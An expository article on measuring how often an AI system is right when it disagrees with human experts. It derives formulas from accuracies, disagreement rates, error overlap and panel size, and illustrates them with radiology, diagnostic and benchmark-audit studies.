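# Measuring how often AI is right when it disagrees with experts

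## Why overall accuracy does not show who is right in a disagreement

Researchers who compare an artificial intelligence (AI) system with human experts usually give both the same cases and count how many each gets right. For example, a radiologist and a program might read the same X-rays and have overall accuracies of, say, 96% and 95%. Someone who has to act on the answers often needs a different figure. If the program marks a fracture and the radiologist sees none, the treating doctor wants to know how often the program is right when the two disagree. This rate is the AI's disagreement-conditional accuracy.

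Radiologists already face this problem. In Knowable Magazine, Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, imagines an AI tool that finds 95% of the nodules on chest scans, while radiologists find 90%. Radiologists will still catch some of the 5% that the tool misses. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, adds in the same article that telling radiologists "95 percent" is not enough, because they also need to know when the tool tends to fail.

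### A table of 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI and an expert answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions without seeing each other's answers, and the correct answers later become known. The counts below are invented but roughly similar to what good diagnostic software produces.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 930 | 35 | 965 |
| AI wrong | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Total | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

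The AI's overall accuracy, written *a*, is 965 in 1,000, or 96.5%. The expert's, written *h*, is 95.5%. With only two possible answers, the parties disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which happens in 35 + 25 = 60 cases. The disagreement rate *d* is therefore 6%. The AI is right in 35 of those 60, so its disagreement-conditional accuracy *q* is about 58%. (The philosopher Adam Elga builds his account of disagreement between people on the same conditional probability.)

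The two accuracies do not determine *q*, because they come from the margins of the table, while *q* comes from two cells inside it. Suppose the AI is still right in 965 cases and the expert in 955, but they never err on the same case. Then the AI alone is right in 45 cases and the expert alone in 35, so *q* is 56%. If the expert instead misses every case the AI misses, the AI alone is right in 10 cases and the expert alone in none, so *q* is 100%. For yes-or-no questions, though, the party that is more accurate over the same cases must be right in more than half of the disagreements.

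### How little the disputes weigh in the total

Overall accuracy is an average over two groups of cases. Write *g* for the AI's accuracy in the cases where it and the expert agree. Then

*a* = (1 − *d*)*g* + *dq*.

In the table, *g* is 930 out of 940, or about 99%, so the agreements contribute 0.94 × 0.99, or about 93 percentage points, to overall accuracy. The disputes can add at most 6 more. Overall accuracy *a* is therefore about 93% if the AI is wrong in every dispute with the expert (*q* = 0) and about 99% if it is right in every one (*q* = 100%). A purchaser who read "93% accurate" on a label would have little reason to suspect that the AI was wrong every time it disagreed with the expert.

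Real data show the same split, though less starkly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people and AI systems judged the same cases, including skin lesions, deepfake videos and hotel reviews. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall. It correctly contradicted a person's unaided judgment in 21% of cases and wrongly contradicted it in 13%, so it was right in about 62% of disagreements (*q*). By subtraction, it was right in roughly 85% of the cases where it agreed with the person, which is why its overall accuracy overstates how often it was right when they disagreed.

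Disputed cases are probably harder, but the gap alone does not prove it. In a yes-or-no dispute exactly one party is wrong, so the two parties' accuracies on disputed cases must add up to 100%, however easy the cases are. A third party's performance on the same cases is better evidence. In a psychiatric test described in *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), language models did worse on cases where two psychiatrists had disagreed about the diagnosis or about whether there was enough information to make one. But the reference diagnosis is also less reliable where psychiatrists disagree, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the reference. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) selected 161 South African hospital cases in which AI models and ward doctors conflicted most, on the reasoning that one side or the other had probably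 made a mistake. Selecting cases this way fills the set with errors, so a low score on it would not show that the cases are inherently hard.

Either way, nobody should carry an overall accuracy of 95% over to a dispute as a 95% chance that the AI is right.

### The same AI against different experts

An AI does not have one value of *q*. It has one for each expert, or kind of expert, with whom it disagrees. Take an AI that is 95% accurate on yes-or-no questions, and suppose that its errors are independent of the expert's, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. A short formula then gives these results:

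| Expert's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Share in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 230 | 83% |
| 90% | 140 | 68% |
| 95% | 95 | 50% |
| 99% | 59 | 16% |

The AI is the same in every row, but most disagreements with a weak expert come from the expert's mistakes, while most disagreements with a very strong expert come from the AI's. Langlotz's hypothetical example, with 95% for the tool and 90% for the expert, belongs in the second row if one counts only real nodules and assumes that the two miss nodules independently. The tool would then find about two thirds of the nodules that only one of them finds.

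Two studies of medical images come close to this experiment. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, ran fracture-detection software over 1,174 cases that radiologists had already reported without it. The software was right in 1,065 cases (90.7%) and the radiologists in 1,085 (92.4%), and the two disagreed in 182. Those counts imply that the software was right in 81 disputes and the radiologists in 101, so *q* was about 45%. This is almost exactly what we would expect if the software's errors were independent of the radiologists'. One specialist in bone and muscle imaging judged which answers were correct, so the figure depends on that person's reading.

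*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) tested three programs that look for bleeding in the brain, using 3,409 scans from Moscow hospitals. Taken together, the programs were 90.1% accurate, nearly the same as the fracture software. But the radiologists were 99.5% accurate, and the AI was right in 16 of the 354 disagreements, or about 4.5%. Most of the rest were false alarms by the programs, which raised 293 compared with the radiologists' 4.

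The gap between the 4.5% in Moscow and the 45% in the fracture study is too large to dismiss, but the two figures measure different things. The Moscow radiologists could look at the AI's output before writing their reports. Whenever they adopted a correct finding from it, a disagreement in which the AI would have been right dropped out of the count. The 4.5% therefore covers only the disagreements that remained after the radiologists could consult the AI.

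Two of the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled avoid this difficulty because they include people who judged alone. These people were lay participants rather than experts, but the arithmetic is the same. In one dataset, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was 87% accurate, the people were 51% accurate, and the two disagreed on 49% of reviews. In the other, people sorted book reviews into positive and negative. The AI was 84% accurate, the people were 88% accurate, and they disagreed on 22% of reviews. These rates imply that the AI was right in about 87% of the disagreements over hotel reviews but only about 41% of those over book reviews, even though its overall accuracy was similar on both tasks.

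*q* can also vary with experience within one profession. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* found that the same AI was right in a larger share of its disagreements with junior residents than with consultants. A report of *q* that says only "experts" therefore omits information needed to interpret it, such as their profession and level of experience.

### When experts wrote the answer key

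All of this assumes that somebody knows the true answers. Many tests only score the AI against an answer key, which experts very often wrote. If the key is the expert's own answer, every disagreement counts as an AI error, so *q* is zero no matter who is right.

In the 1,000 cases above, the AI would score 94% against such a key instead of 96.5%. It would lose credit for the 35 answers in which it corrected the expert and get credit for the 10 in which it repeated the expert's mistake. The expert would score 100%, as would an AI that copied all the expert's answers, including the wrong ones. An AI that made no mistakes would score 95.5%.

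Regulators faced this problem well before current AI systems existed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often reviews new diagnostic tests whose makers have compared them with an older, imperfect test. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) points out that poor agreement may mean the new test is worse or better than the old one, and that there is "no statistical solution" for telling which from the comparison alone. The FDA asks manufacturers to call the resulting figures percent agreement and to keep the usual terms of accuracy for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing the truth. The same practice would help with AI benchmarks, because a score against experts' answers measures agreement with those experts.

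The problem is harder to see in a more common arrangement. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reuses a large collection of screening mammograms in which two doctors read each case independently and a third, consensus label decides when they differ. When the two doctors agree, their finding is treated as the truth. An AI that contradicts both of them is therefore wrong by definition, though these might be the disputes people are most curious about.

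Scoring AI against an expert answer key can hide errors in the key itself. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty members and graduate researchers audited six physics benchmarks, mainly using answers from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol. Of 308 error cases, they traced 194 to a defective question or reference solution, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for a formula for the tension in a rope because the model had written it in a different but algebraically equal form.

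These counts do not convert directly into *q*. For example, in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of questions contributed by experts, the auditors examined 98 questions on which all of the model's attempts had been marked wrong. The model was wrong on 8. Another 4 were grading errors, with no real disagreement, and the remaining 86 had a defective question or key. In some of those 86, the key was wrong and the model may have been right, while others had no single correct answer, like a problem in another of the benchmarks that asked for an energy but left out a convention that changes the result by a factor of four. The audit is strong evidence that most of the rejections were not the model's fault, but it does not establish in how many of the 86 the model was right.

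A smaller example of the same reversal comes from medicine. Bassett and colleagues used panels of two senior specialists as the reference for 300 inpatient cases, so any AI diagnosis that conflicted with a panel's counted as wrong. The researchers then gave the 20 cases in which the panels and the models' consensus diverged most to the two most senior panels, whose verdicts favored the models. Twenty cases chosen for extreme conflict cannot establish how often the models are right when they disagree with specialists, and the senior specialists could see both diagnoses. But without the second review, these cases would have remained recorded as AI errors.

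A key can also leave out doubts that the experts had. *Position* (2026), an essay on how datasets get their labels, discusses a widely used collection of mushroom descriptions taken from a field guide. Its only labels are "edible" and "poisonous", and it no longer records which mushrooms were of unknown edibility. A program that contradicts the key on one of those mushrooms is marked wrong, even though the experts had left the question open.

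If different experts write the answer key, *q* is no longer automatically zero. But it will still be too low if those experts tend to make the same mistakes as the expert in the dispute, because the key will list those mistakes as correct answers.

### Errors that no disagreement reveals

In the table, *q* concerns 60 of the 1,000 cases. In 10 of the other 940, the AI and the expert gave the same wrong answer. As the FDA guidance notes, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." A study that checks only disagreements will miss these 10 cases.

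The counts in the fracture study imply 8 such cases out of 1,174. Gurabi and colleagues describe a joint miss in which neither the radiologist nor the software saw a small fracture at the back of a wrist bone in a 41-year-old woman with pain in her left wrist. In Moscow, Khoruzhaya and colleagues found no bleeding that both sides had missed. But the experts who set the reference had access to both the radiologists' reports and the AI's results, and a joint miss is the error such experts are least likely to notice. The study also had only 12 misses by radiologists, so the researchers estimate that the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 26.5%.

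Joint errors can increase without changing *q*. Suppose that in the table the AI alone is right in 21 cases instead of 35, the expert alone is right in 15 instead of 25, and both are wrong in the remaining 24 of those cases. The AI is still right in 58% of disagreements, but the number of cases in which both are wrong has risen from 10 to 34, and there are fewer disagreements to prompt a review.

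When a question has more than two possible answers, the AI and the expert can disagree and both be wrong. When that happens, 1 − *q* is no longer the expert's share. *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* gives an example from the staging of rectal cancer. An AI and radiologists agreed on 35 of 46 cases, and pathology proved them right in 33, so both were wrong in the other two. In total, the radiologists made 8 errors and the AI made 9. If those totals cover the same 46 cases, the AI was right in 4 of the 11 disagreements, the radiologists were right in 5, and both were wrong in 2.

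Finally, *q* counts every dispute equally, however serious an error would be. In the fracture study, 134 of the 182 disputes concerned real fractures, and the software was right in 63 of them. In the other 48 there was no fracture, and the software was right in 18. A hospital that is more concerned about missed fractures than false alarms would want the results for these two groups reported separately.

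## Calculating who is probably right from accuracy and disagreement rates

Many studies report how accurate an AI and a group of experts were. Some also report how often the two disagreed, but not who was right when they did. For yes-or-no questions, the two accuracy rates and the disagreement rate are enough to calculate *q* exactly.

### The formula for yes-or-no questions

Write *b* for the share of cases that both parties get right. The AI is right in those cases and in a share *q* of the disagreements, so *a* = *b* + *dq*. The expert is right in the remaining disagreements, so *h* = *b* + *d*(1 − *q*). Subtracting one equation from the other removes *b*:

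*a* − *h* = *d*(2*q* − 1), and therefore *q* = 1/2 + (*a* − *h*)/(2*d*).

In the table of 1,000 cases, *a* − *h* is one percentage point and *d* is 6%, so *q* is 0.5 + 0.01/0.12, or 58%. That matches the direct count of 35 in 60.

If *a* is larger than *h*, *q* must be above one half, so whichever party is more accurate on the same cases is right in most of the disagreements. The AI's accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the disagreement rate together determine *q* exactly. We can infer little about *q* from the AI's accuracy alone, because an AI that is 95% accurate is wrong in every disagreement with a perfect expert but could be right in every disagreement with a weaker one.

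Even when the expert's accuracy is unknown, *a* and *d* set a minimum for *q*. The AI cannot make more mistakes in the disagreements than it makes in total, so *q* is at least 1 − (1 − *a*)/*d*. An AI that is 95% accurate and contradicts the expert in 20% of cases must be right in at least three quarters of those disagreements. If it contradicts the expert in only 4% of cases, the formula gives no useful minimum, since the AI could be wrong in all of them.

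Agreements drop out of the formula because each one, right or wrong, changes both accuracies by the same amount. Other scores lack this property. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows this for F1, a common score that combines the share of real positives a program finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. In the paper's example, two programs disagree on three items out of ten. One answers yes to all three and the other answers no, and the true answer is yes for only one. The program that answered no is therefore 10 percentage points more accurate, whatever the truth about the other seven items. But either program can have the higher F1 score, depending on those seven, so a paper's F1 scores can't be used in the formula in place of accuracies.

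### Why the figures must come from the same cases

Dividing by 2*d* magnifies small differences. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), a paper on choosing which examples to label when training a program, uses the same fact. The gap between two programs' error rates grows by a factor of 1/*d* when one looks only at the cases where they disagree, so checking those cases directly makes a small difference in overall accuracy easy to see. But calculating *q* from published accuracies also magnifies any errors in them. With a disagreement rate of 6%, an error of one percentage point in *a* − *h* moves *q* by about 8 points.

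The usual way to make such an error is to take the AI's accuracy from one study and the expert's from another. A comparison of two programs shows how far off this can be. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) tested whether an updated program was better than its predecessor at recognizing false alarms from implanted heart monitors. The two programs gave different answers on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts reviewed only those. The researchers took the old program's performance from an earlier study and added the difference between the programs in the 307 disagreements. They calculated that the new program correctly rejected 87.5% of false alarms, compared with 72.7% for the old one. Their figures imply that the new program was right in about 280 of the 307 disagreements.

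They then had experts label every one of 1,372 recordings from other patients. The new program rejected 88.9% of the false alarms, close to the calculated figure. But the old program now rejected 81.4%, so the gap was 7.5 points instead of nearly 15. Comparing the new program's result on this set with the old program's result from the earlier study would have given a gap of about 16 points, more than twice its real size.

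Sometimes the formula alone reveals that the figures are mismatched. Accuracies of 95% and 85% with a disagreement rate of 8% give a *q* of 112%, which is impossible. Either the three figures come from different sets of cases, or the questions were scored in different ways. The formula won't reveal a mismatch that gives a plausible *q*.

### When a study leaves out the disagreement rate

The two accuracies alone can only narrow *q* to a range. Suppose the AI is 95% accurate and the expert 90%. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 mistakes and the expert makes 100, but we don't know how many cases both get wrong.

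| Cases both get wrong | Disagreements | AI right | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 67% |
| 5 | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| 20 | 110 | 80 | 73% |
| 35 | 80 | 65 | 81% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Each additional shared mistake turns two disagreements into two agreements, one in which both parties are wrong and one in which both are right. The AI and the expert are then each right in one fewer disagreement. Because the expert was right in fewer disagreements to begin with, the share in which the expert is right falls. If the expert also makes every mistake the AI makes, the expert is never right when they disagree.

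Reported accuracies of 95% and 90% therefore guarantee a *q* of at least 67%, which is already informative. The effect of the overlap depends on the gap between the accuracies. If the two parties are equally accurate, *q* is 50% however many mistakes they share, unless they share all of them, in which case they never disagree and *q* is undefined.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure how much a language model's mistakes overlap with their clinicians' before adopting it. They point out that two models can both be 90% accurate, yet one may fail where the clinicians fail while the other catches the clinicians' mistakes. In their worked example, only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If the mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases. For yes-or-no questions, the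 extra overlap hardly changes *q*, the chance that the model is right when the two disagree, which is 57% in the example and would be 56% if the mistakes were unrelated. But it more than doubles the number of mistakes that neither can catch.

### When the errors are independent

If the two parties' errors are independent, the two accuracies are enough. The AI is right and the expert wrong in a share *a*(1 − *h*) of cases, and the reverse happens in a share *h*(1 − *a*). These are the only two kinds of disagreement, so

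*q* = *a*(1 − *h*)/[*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

This formula produced the table of experts of different strengths in the previous section. It is easier to use with odds. An AI that is 95% accurate is right 19 times for each mistake, and an expert who is 90% accurate is right 9 times. The odds that the AI is right in a disagreement are therefore 19 to 9, which is a 68% probability.

The denominator is the disagreement rate expected if the errors are independent. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict how often a second person will have to settle a dispute between a first person and a machine. Comparing the expected rate with the observed rate is a quick test of independence. For the hotel reviews described earlier, with accuracies of 87% and 51%, both rates were 49%. For the book reviews, the expected rate was 24% and the observed rate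 was 22%. In both datasets, the independence formula would have given nearly the right *q*.

Two parties can agree on most cases without making the same mistakes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision programs and people group shapes, notes that two parties who are each 95% accurate will agree on 90.5% of cases even if their errors are unrelated, mostly because both are right. To measure shared errors, *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, using Cohen's kappa (κ). Kappa is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the two parties succeed and fail on the same cases.

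For yes-or-no questions, κ is the proportion by which shared errors reduce the expected number of disagreements. Substituting this into the first formula gives a simple correction. If *q*₀ is the figure under independence, then

*q* = 1/2 + (*q*₀ − 1/2)/(1 − κ).

Shared errors push *q* away from 50%, in favor of whichever party is more accurate. With κ at 0.2, the 95% accurate AI is right in 72% of its disagreements with the 90% accurate expert instead of 68%, and in 8% of its disagreements with a 99% accurate expert instead of 16%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that the gap between the two accuracies limits the possible values of κ. With accuracies of 95% and 90%, κ cannot exceed about 0.64, at which point *q* reaches 100%.

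The overlap between human and AI errors varies a good deal in practice. Geirhos and colleagues had people and image-recognition networks classify distorted pictures, and in two of three experiments their errors overlapped little more than expected by chance. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, by Berger and colleagues, reanalyzed six datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake videos and forecasts of world events. In these datasets, people and machines agreed more often than expected from their accuracies alone. When *d* is missing, it is reasonable to start by assuming that errors are independent, but the true *q* will probably be somewhat further from 50% than the resulting estimate.

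### When some cases are harder than others

Two parties who never communicate can still make mistakes on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 software experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests of each version, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even programs with different designs will fail together if some inputs are harder than others.

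A small example shows what this does to disagreements. Suppose 90% of cases are easy, and both the AI and the expert get 99% of them right. On the remaining 10% the AI is right 60% of the time and the expert 80%. Within each group their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 cases, one would expect roughly these numbers:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
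| Only the AI right | 89 | 120 | 209 |
| Only the expert right | 89 | 320 | 409 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 80 | 81 |
| Disagreements | 178 | 440 | 618 |
| Share in which the AI is right | 50% | 27% | 34% |

The AI is 95% accurate overall and the expert 97%. Hard cases make up 10% of all cases but account for 71% of disagreements. The AI is right in half of the disagreements on easy cases and 27% of those on hard cases, or 34% overall. Someone who sided with the AI because it is 95% accurate would be wrong in about two-thirds of disagreements.

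The exact formula still works here and gives 0.5 + (0.951 − 0.971)/(2 × 0.0618) = 34%. The independence formula, applied to the overall accuracies, gives 37%. It predicts 752 disagreements instead of 618, and that both parties will be wrong in about 14 cases instead of 81. So ignoring difficulty barely changes *q* in this example but seriously understates the number of mistakes that nobody will notice.

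When an expert and an AI disagree on a hard case, either may be more likely to be right. If the two accuracies on hard cases were swapped, the AI would be right in 66% of disagreements. In Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, doctors and a medical AI system called Doctorina diagnosed 150 invented primary-care patients. As cases became more complex, the doctors' accuracy fell from 64% to 47% and then to 37%, while Doctorina's was 84%, 79% and 80%. The most complex group had only 15 cases, and the results are also compatible with a constant gap in accuracy, but they don't support the idea that the AI does worst relative to doctors on the hardest cases.

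The side that is usually right in disagreements overall can also be usually wrong in the ones that matter most. Suppose the AI gets 99.9% of easy cases right and the expert 98%, while on hard cases the AI gets 60% and the expert 70%. The AI is then slightly more accurate overall and is right in 55% of all disagreements, but that includes 95% of the easy ones, which mostly come from slips by the expert, and only 39% of the hard ones. The formula *q* = 1/2 + (*a* − *h*)/(2*d*) applies within any group of cases, as long as all three figures come from that group. If a study reports accuracy separately for simple and complex cases, *q* is worth calculating separately too.

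### When there are more than two possible answers

With three or more possible answers, both parties to a disagreement can be wrong, as in the rectal cancer example. Let *q* still be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, and let *q*ₑ be the share in which the expert is right. Subtracting the accuracies as before gives

*a* − *h* = *d*(*q* − *q*ₑ).

The accuracies and the disagreement rate now determine only the difference between the two shares. Take an AI that is 60% accurate, an expert who is 55% accurate, and a disagreement rate of 40%. The difference must be 12.5 percentage points. Both of the following sets of 1,000 cases satisfy these figures:

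| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 375 | 540 |
| Only the AI right | 225 | 60 |
| Only the expert right | 175 | 10 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0 | 330 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 225 | 60 |
| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | 56% | 15% |
| Share in which the expert is right | 44% | 2.5% |

In Set A, someone who always sides with the AI is right a little more than half the time. In Set B, the AI is six times as likely as the expert to be right, but it is still wrong in 85% of disagreements, so the sensible response is to look for a third answer.

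The yes-or-no formula therefore gives only the highest possible value of *q*. To get the actual value, one also needs the share of disagreements in which both are wrong. Writing *w* for that share,

*q* = (1 − *w*)/2 + (*a* − *h*)/(2*d*).

In Set B, *w* is 82.5%, and the formula gives 8.75% + 6.25%, or 15%.

How large *w* is depends partly on whether people and machines that are wrong tend to choose the same wrong answer. If they do, the case counts as an agreement and disappears from the disputes. Suppose that the 60% accurate AI and the 55% accurate expert are right or wrong independently of each other. If their wrong answers never match, the AI is right in 40% of disagreements. If the wrong answers match 60% of the time, the figure is 48%, and if they always match it is 55%. (In this example *d* is not fixed at 40%. It falls from 67% to 49% as more wrong answers match.)

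The best measurements of matching wrong answers compare AI models with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Language models evidently tend to choose certain wrong options, but these figures do not show whether experts tend to choose them too.

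Some direct evidence comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five language models on 2,133 written cases. Each model listed five possible diagnoses, and doctors listed one or more. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual doctor had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. So in roughly a quarter to a third of all cases, neither list contained the correct diagnosis. When a doctor and a model both put a wrong diagnosis first, they were less likely to have chosen the same one than two models were. Many cases in which both were wrong would therefore have appeared as disagreements. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now far out of date, and current ones would probably miss fewer diagnoses.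 Even so, the result of applying the yes-or-no formula to open-ended diagnoses should be treated as a maximum.

Asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has cancer, avoids the problem but changes which cases count as disagreements. Two doctors who name different benign conditions disagree about the diagnosis but agree that it is not cancer. The resulting *q* applies only to the yes-or-no question.

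### When a whole panel contradicts the AI

Experts often decide difficult matters in groups, and an AI that contradicts five experts seems much less likely to be right than one that contradicts a single expert. If the experts' errors are independent, this is correct, and the effect is very strong. Each additional expert who contradicts the AI on a yes-or-no question multiplies the odds against it by *h*/(1 − *h*). For *n* experts, the odds that the AI is right are

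[*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *h*)/*h*]ⁿ.

If an AI is 95% accurate and independent experts are each 85% accurate, the AI is right in 77% of its disagreements with a single expert. When it disagrees with two experts who agree with each other, it is right 37% of the time. That falls to 9% against three and about 0.3% against five. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for a panel of experts without the AI. With these numbers, five experts who agree are right 99.98% of the time.

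But experts in one field are not independent in this way. They have read the same textbooks and may rely on the same flawed study. Suppose the whole field is wrong on 5% of questions, and every expert gives the same incorrect answer to them. On the other 95%, the experts are independent and 85% accurate, as before. If the AI does not share the field's mistakes and is 95% accurate on both kinds of question, it is right in about 69% of its disagreements with a unanimous panel of five.

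The change comes from mistakes that the whole field shares. In 10,000 questions, the field is collectively wrong on 500, and the AI answers 475 of those correctly. On the other 9,500, the AI makes 475 mistakes, and all five experts are right in about 211 of those cases. All five experts are wrong by coincidence, with the AI right, in less than one case on average. The AI is therefore right in about 476 of 687 disagreements, and 475 of those 476 come from the field's shared mistakes.

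If the AI has learned the same mistakes from the same textbooks, it agrees with the panel on those 500 questions. It is then right in about 0.3% of the remaining disagreements, the same as if the field had no shared mistakes, and its overall accuracy is lower, at about 90%. An AI that shares half of the field's mistakes is right in 53% of its disagreements with the panel, and one that shares nine tenths of them is right in 19%.

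The share of questions on which the field is wrong matters just as much. If it is 1% instead of 5%, an AI that shares none of the mistakes is right in 30% of the disagreements. An estimate for a unanimous panel therefore depends mainly on how often the experts are all wrong for the same reason and how often the AI is wrong with them, neither of which can be calculated from individual accuracies.

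#### Larger panels

Adding experts does not solve this problem, and under these assumptions it eventually makes the panel less convincing.

| Experts who all contradict the AI | AI right, if experts err independently | AI right, if the field also errs together on 5% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 82% |
| 3 | 9% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 69% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 84% |
| 20 | practically never | 96% |

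Twenty independent experts who are each 85% accurate would all be right on only about 4% of questions. When all twenty agree, a shared cause is therefore a more likely explanation than twenty independent correct answers, and the only shared cause in this example is a mistake.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. In its model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. The model also includes a small chance that the line-up is biased, for example because the suspect stands out. In a biased line-up, 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and half of suspects are guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence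 than three.

The last rows of the table should not be taken too literally, because the example treats all questions outside the 5% as equally hard. A real field has many questions that nearly every expert answers correctly. Twenty experts agreeing on one of these is not suspicious, and an AI that contradicts them has probably made a mistake. Still, a larger panel reduces only the mistakes that its members make separately.

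#### Do AIs share the experts' mistakes?

There is evidence on both sides, though little of it concerns whole fields. People's choices were more strongly correlated with other people's than with the machine's in five of the six datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. The exception was the dataset on predicting whether offenders would be arrested again, where the difference was small. This suggests that a machine often avoids some of the mistakes that people share. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found that a language model was right in 13 of 40 cases that most doctors in both groups tested had missed.

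Nkansah and colleagues found more overlap between AI and doctor errors. All five AI systems were wrong on eight of the 150 cases, and in seven of those eight, every doctor who had seen the case was wrong too. Each case had only one or two doctors, who were wrong 43% of the time overall, so if the errors were unrelated, we would expect about three such cases at most. Some of the seven may have had a faulty reference diagnosis, which would make everyone appear wrong. If the reference was correct, comparing the AIs with the doctors might never have revealed these mistakes.

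## Defining and collecting the disagreements

To measure *q* directly, researchers need a collection of disagreements, and the result depends on how they assemble it. They have to decide which cases to include, whose answer represents the experts, and how different two answers must be to count as contradictory. They should make these choices before anyone checks who was right, because otherwise they may choose definitions that favor one side, even without meaning to.

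### Which cases to include

A measured *q* applies only to cases like those in the study, so the safest choice is a random or consecutive sample from the setting where people will use the AI. Test sets often have a much higher proportion of sick patients than that setting, because researchers want enough of them to study. Suppose an AI detects 95% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy people, while a doctor detects 85% and clears 97%, and their errors are independent within each group. In a test set where half the people have cancer, the AI is right in 55% of disagreements. In a screening program where 1% have cancer, it is right in 23%, because nearly all the disagreements there concern healthy people, whom the doctor classifies more accurately.

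Choosing difficult cases also changes the result. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) compared an AI's grading of prostate samples with that of pathologists, using a version of kappa for graded answers. The AI scored 0.62 on 548 samples that two pathologists had graded differently, and 0.90 on 347 random samples from another group of patients. The pathologists' agreement with one another also rose, from 0.57–0.67 on the first set to 0.90–0.94 on the second, so the gap in the AI's scores mostly reflects the difference in samples.

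It also matters which questions a study excludes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that searches medical texts before answering questions about skin disease. The study kept only the 2,207 of 4,855 questions for which the system rated the evidence it had found as sufficient. That is reasonable if the assistant won't answer the other questions in practice. Otherwise, the results cover only some of the questions it will answer.

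Researchers should also exclude cases that may have appeared, along with their answers, in a model's training data. For a second test, Chanda and colleagues used case reports published after the models' training data ended. They removed 96 of 1,372 reports because an earlier version, such as a preprint, had been public before the cutoff.

### One expert, several experts or a guideline

Radiologists often contradict one another, so it matters whether an AI contradicts one of them or a whole panel. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected chest X-ray readings from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. It measured how often people disagreed with one another, how often three AI models (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5) disagreed with people, and how often the models disagreed with one another.

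| Finding | Between humans | Between AI and humans | Between AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 31.8% | 32.3% | 33.8% |
| No abnormality | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) | 29.8% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Pneumonia | 32.6% | 20.0% | 28.1% |

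The overall rates are almost identical, but the rates for single findings differ. The models disagreed with people about whether an X-ray was normal far more often than they disagreed with one another, so several AIs that agree cannot replace a human panel.

When two radiologists differ on a yes-or-no finding, an AI contradicts one of them whatever it answers. If two readers differ in 31.8% of cases, an AI that never contradicts them when they agree will still contradict each reader in about 16% of cases on average, about half of the 32.3% in the table. An AI that contradicts one expert is therefore often agreeing with another.

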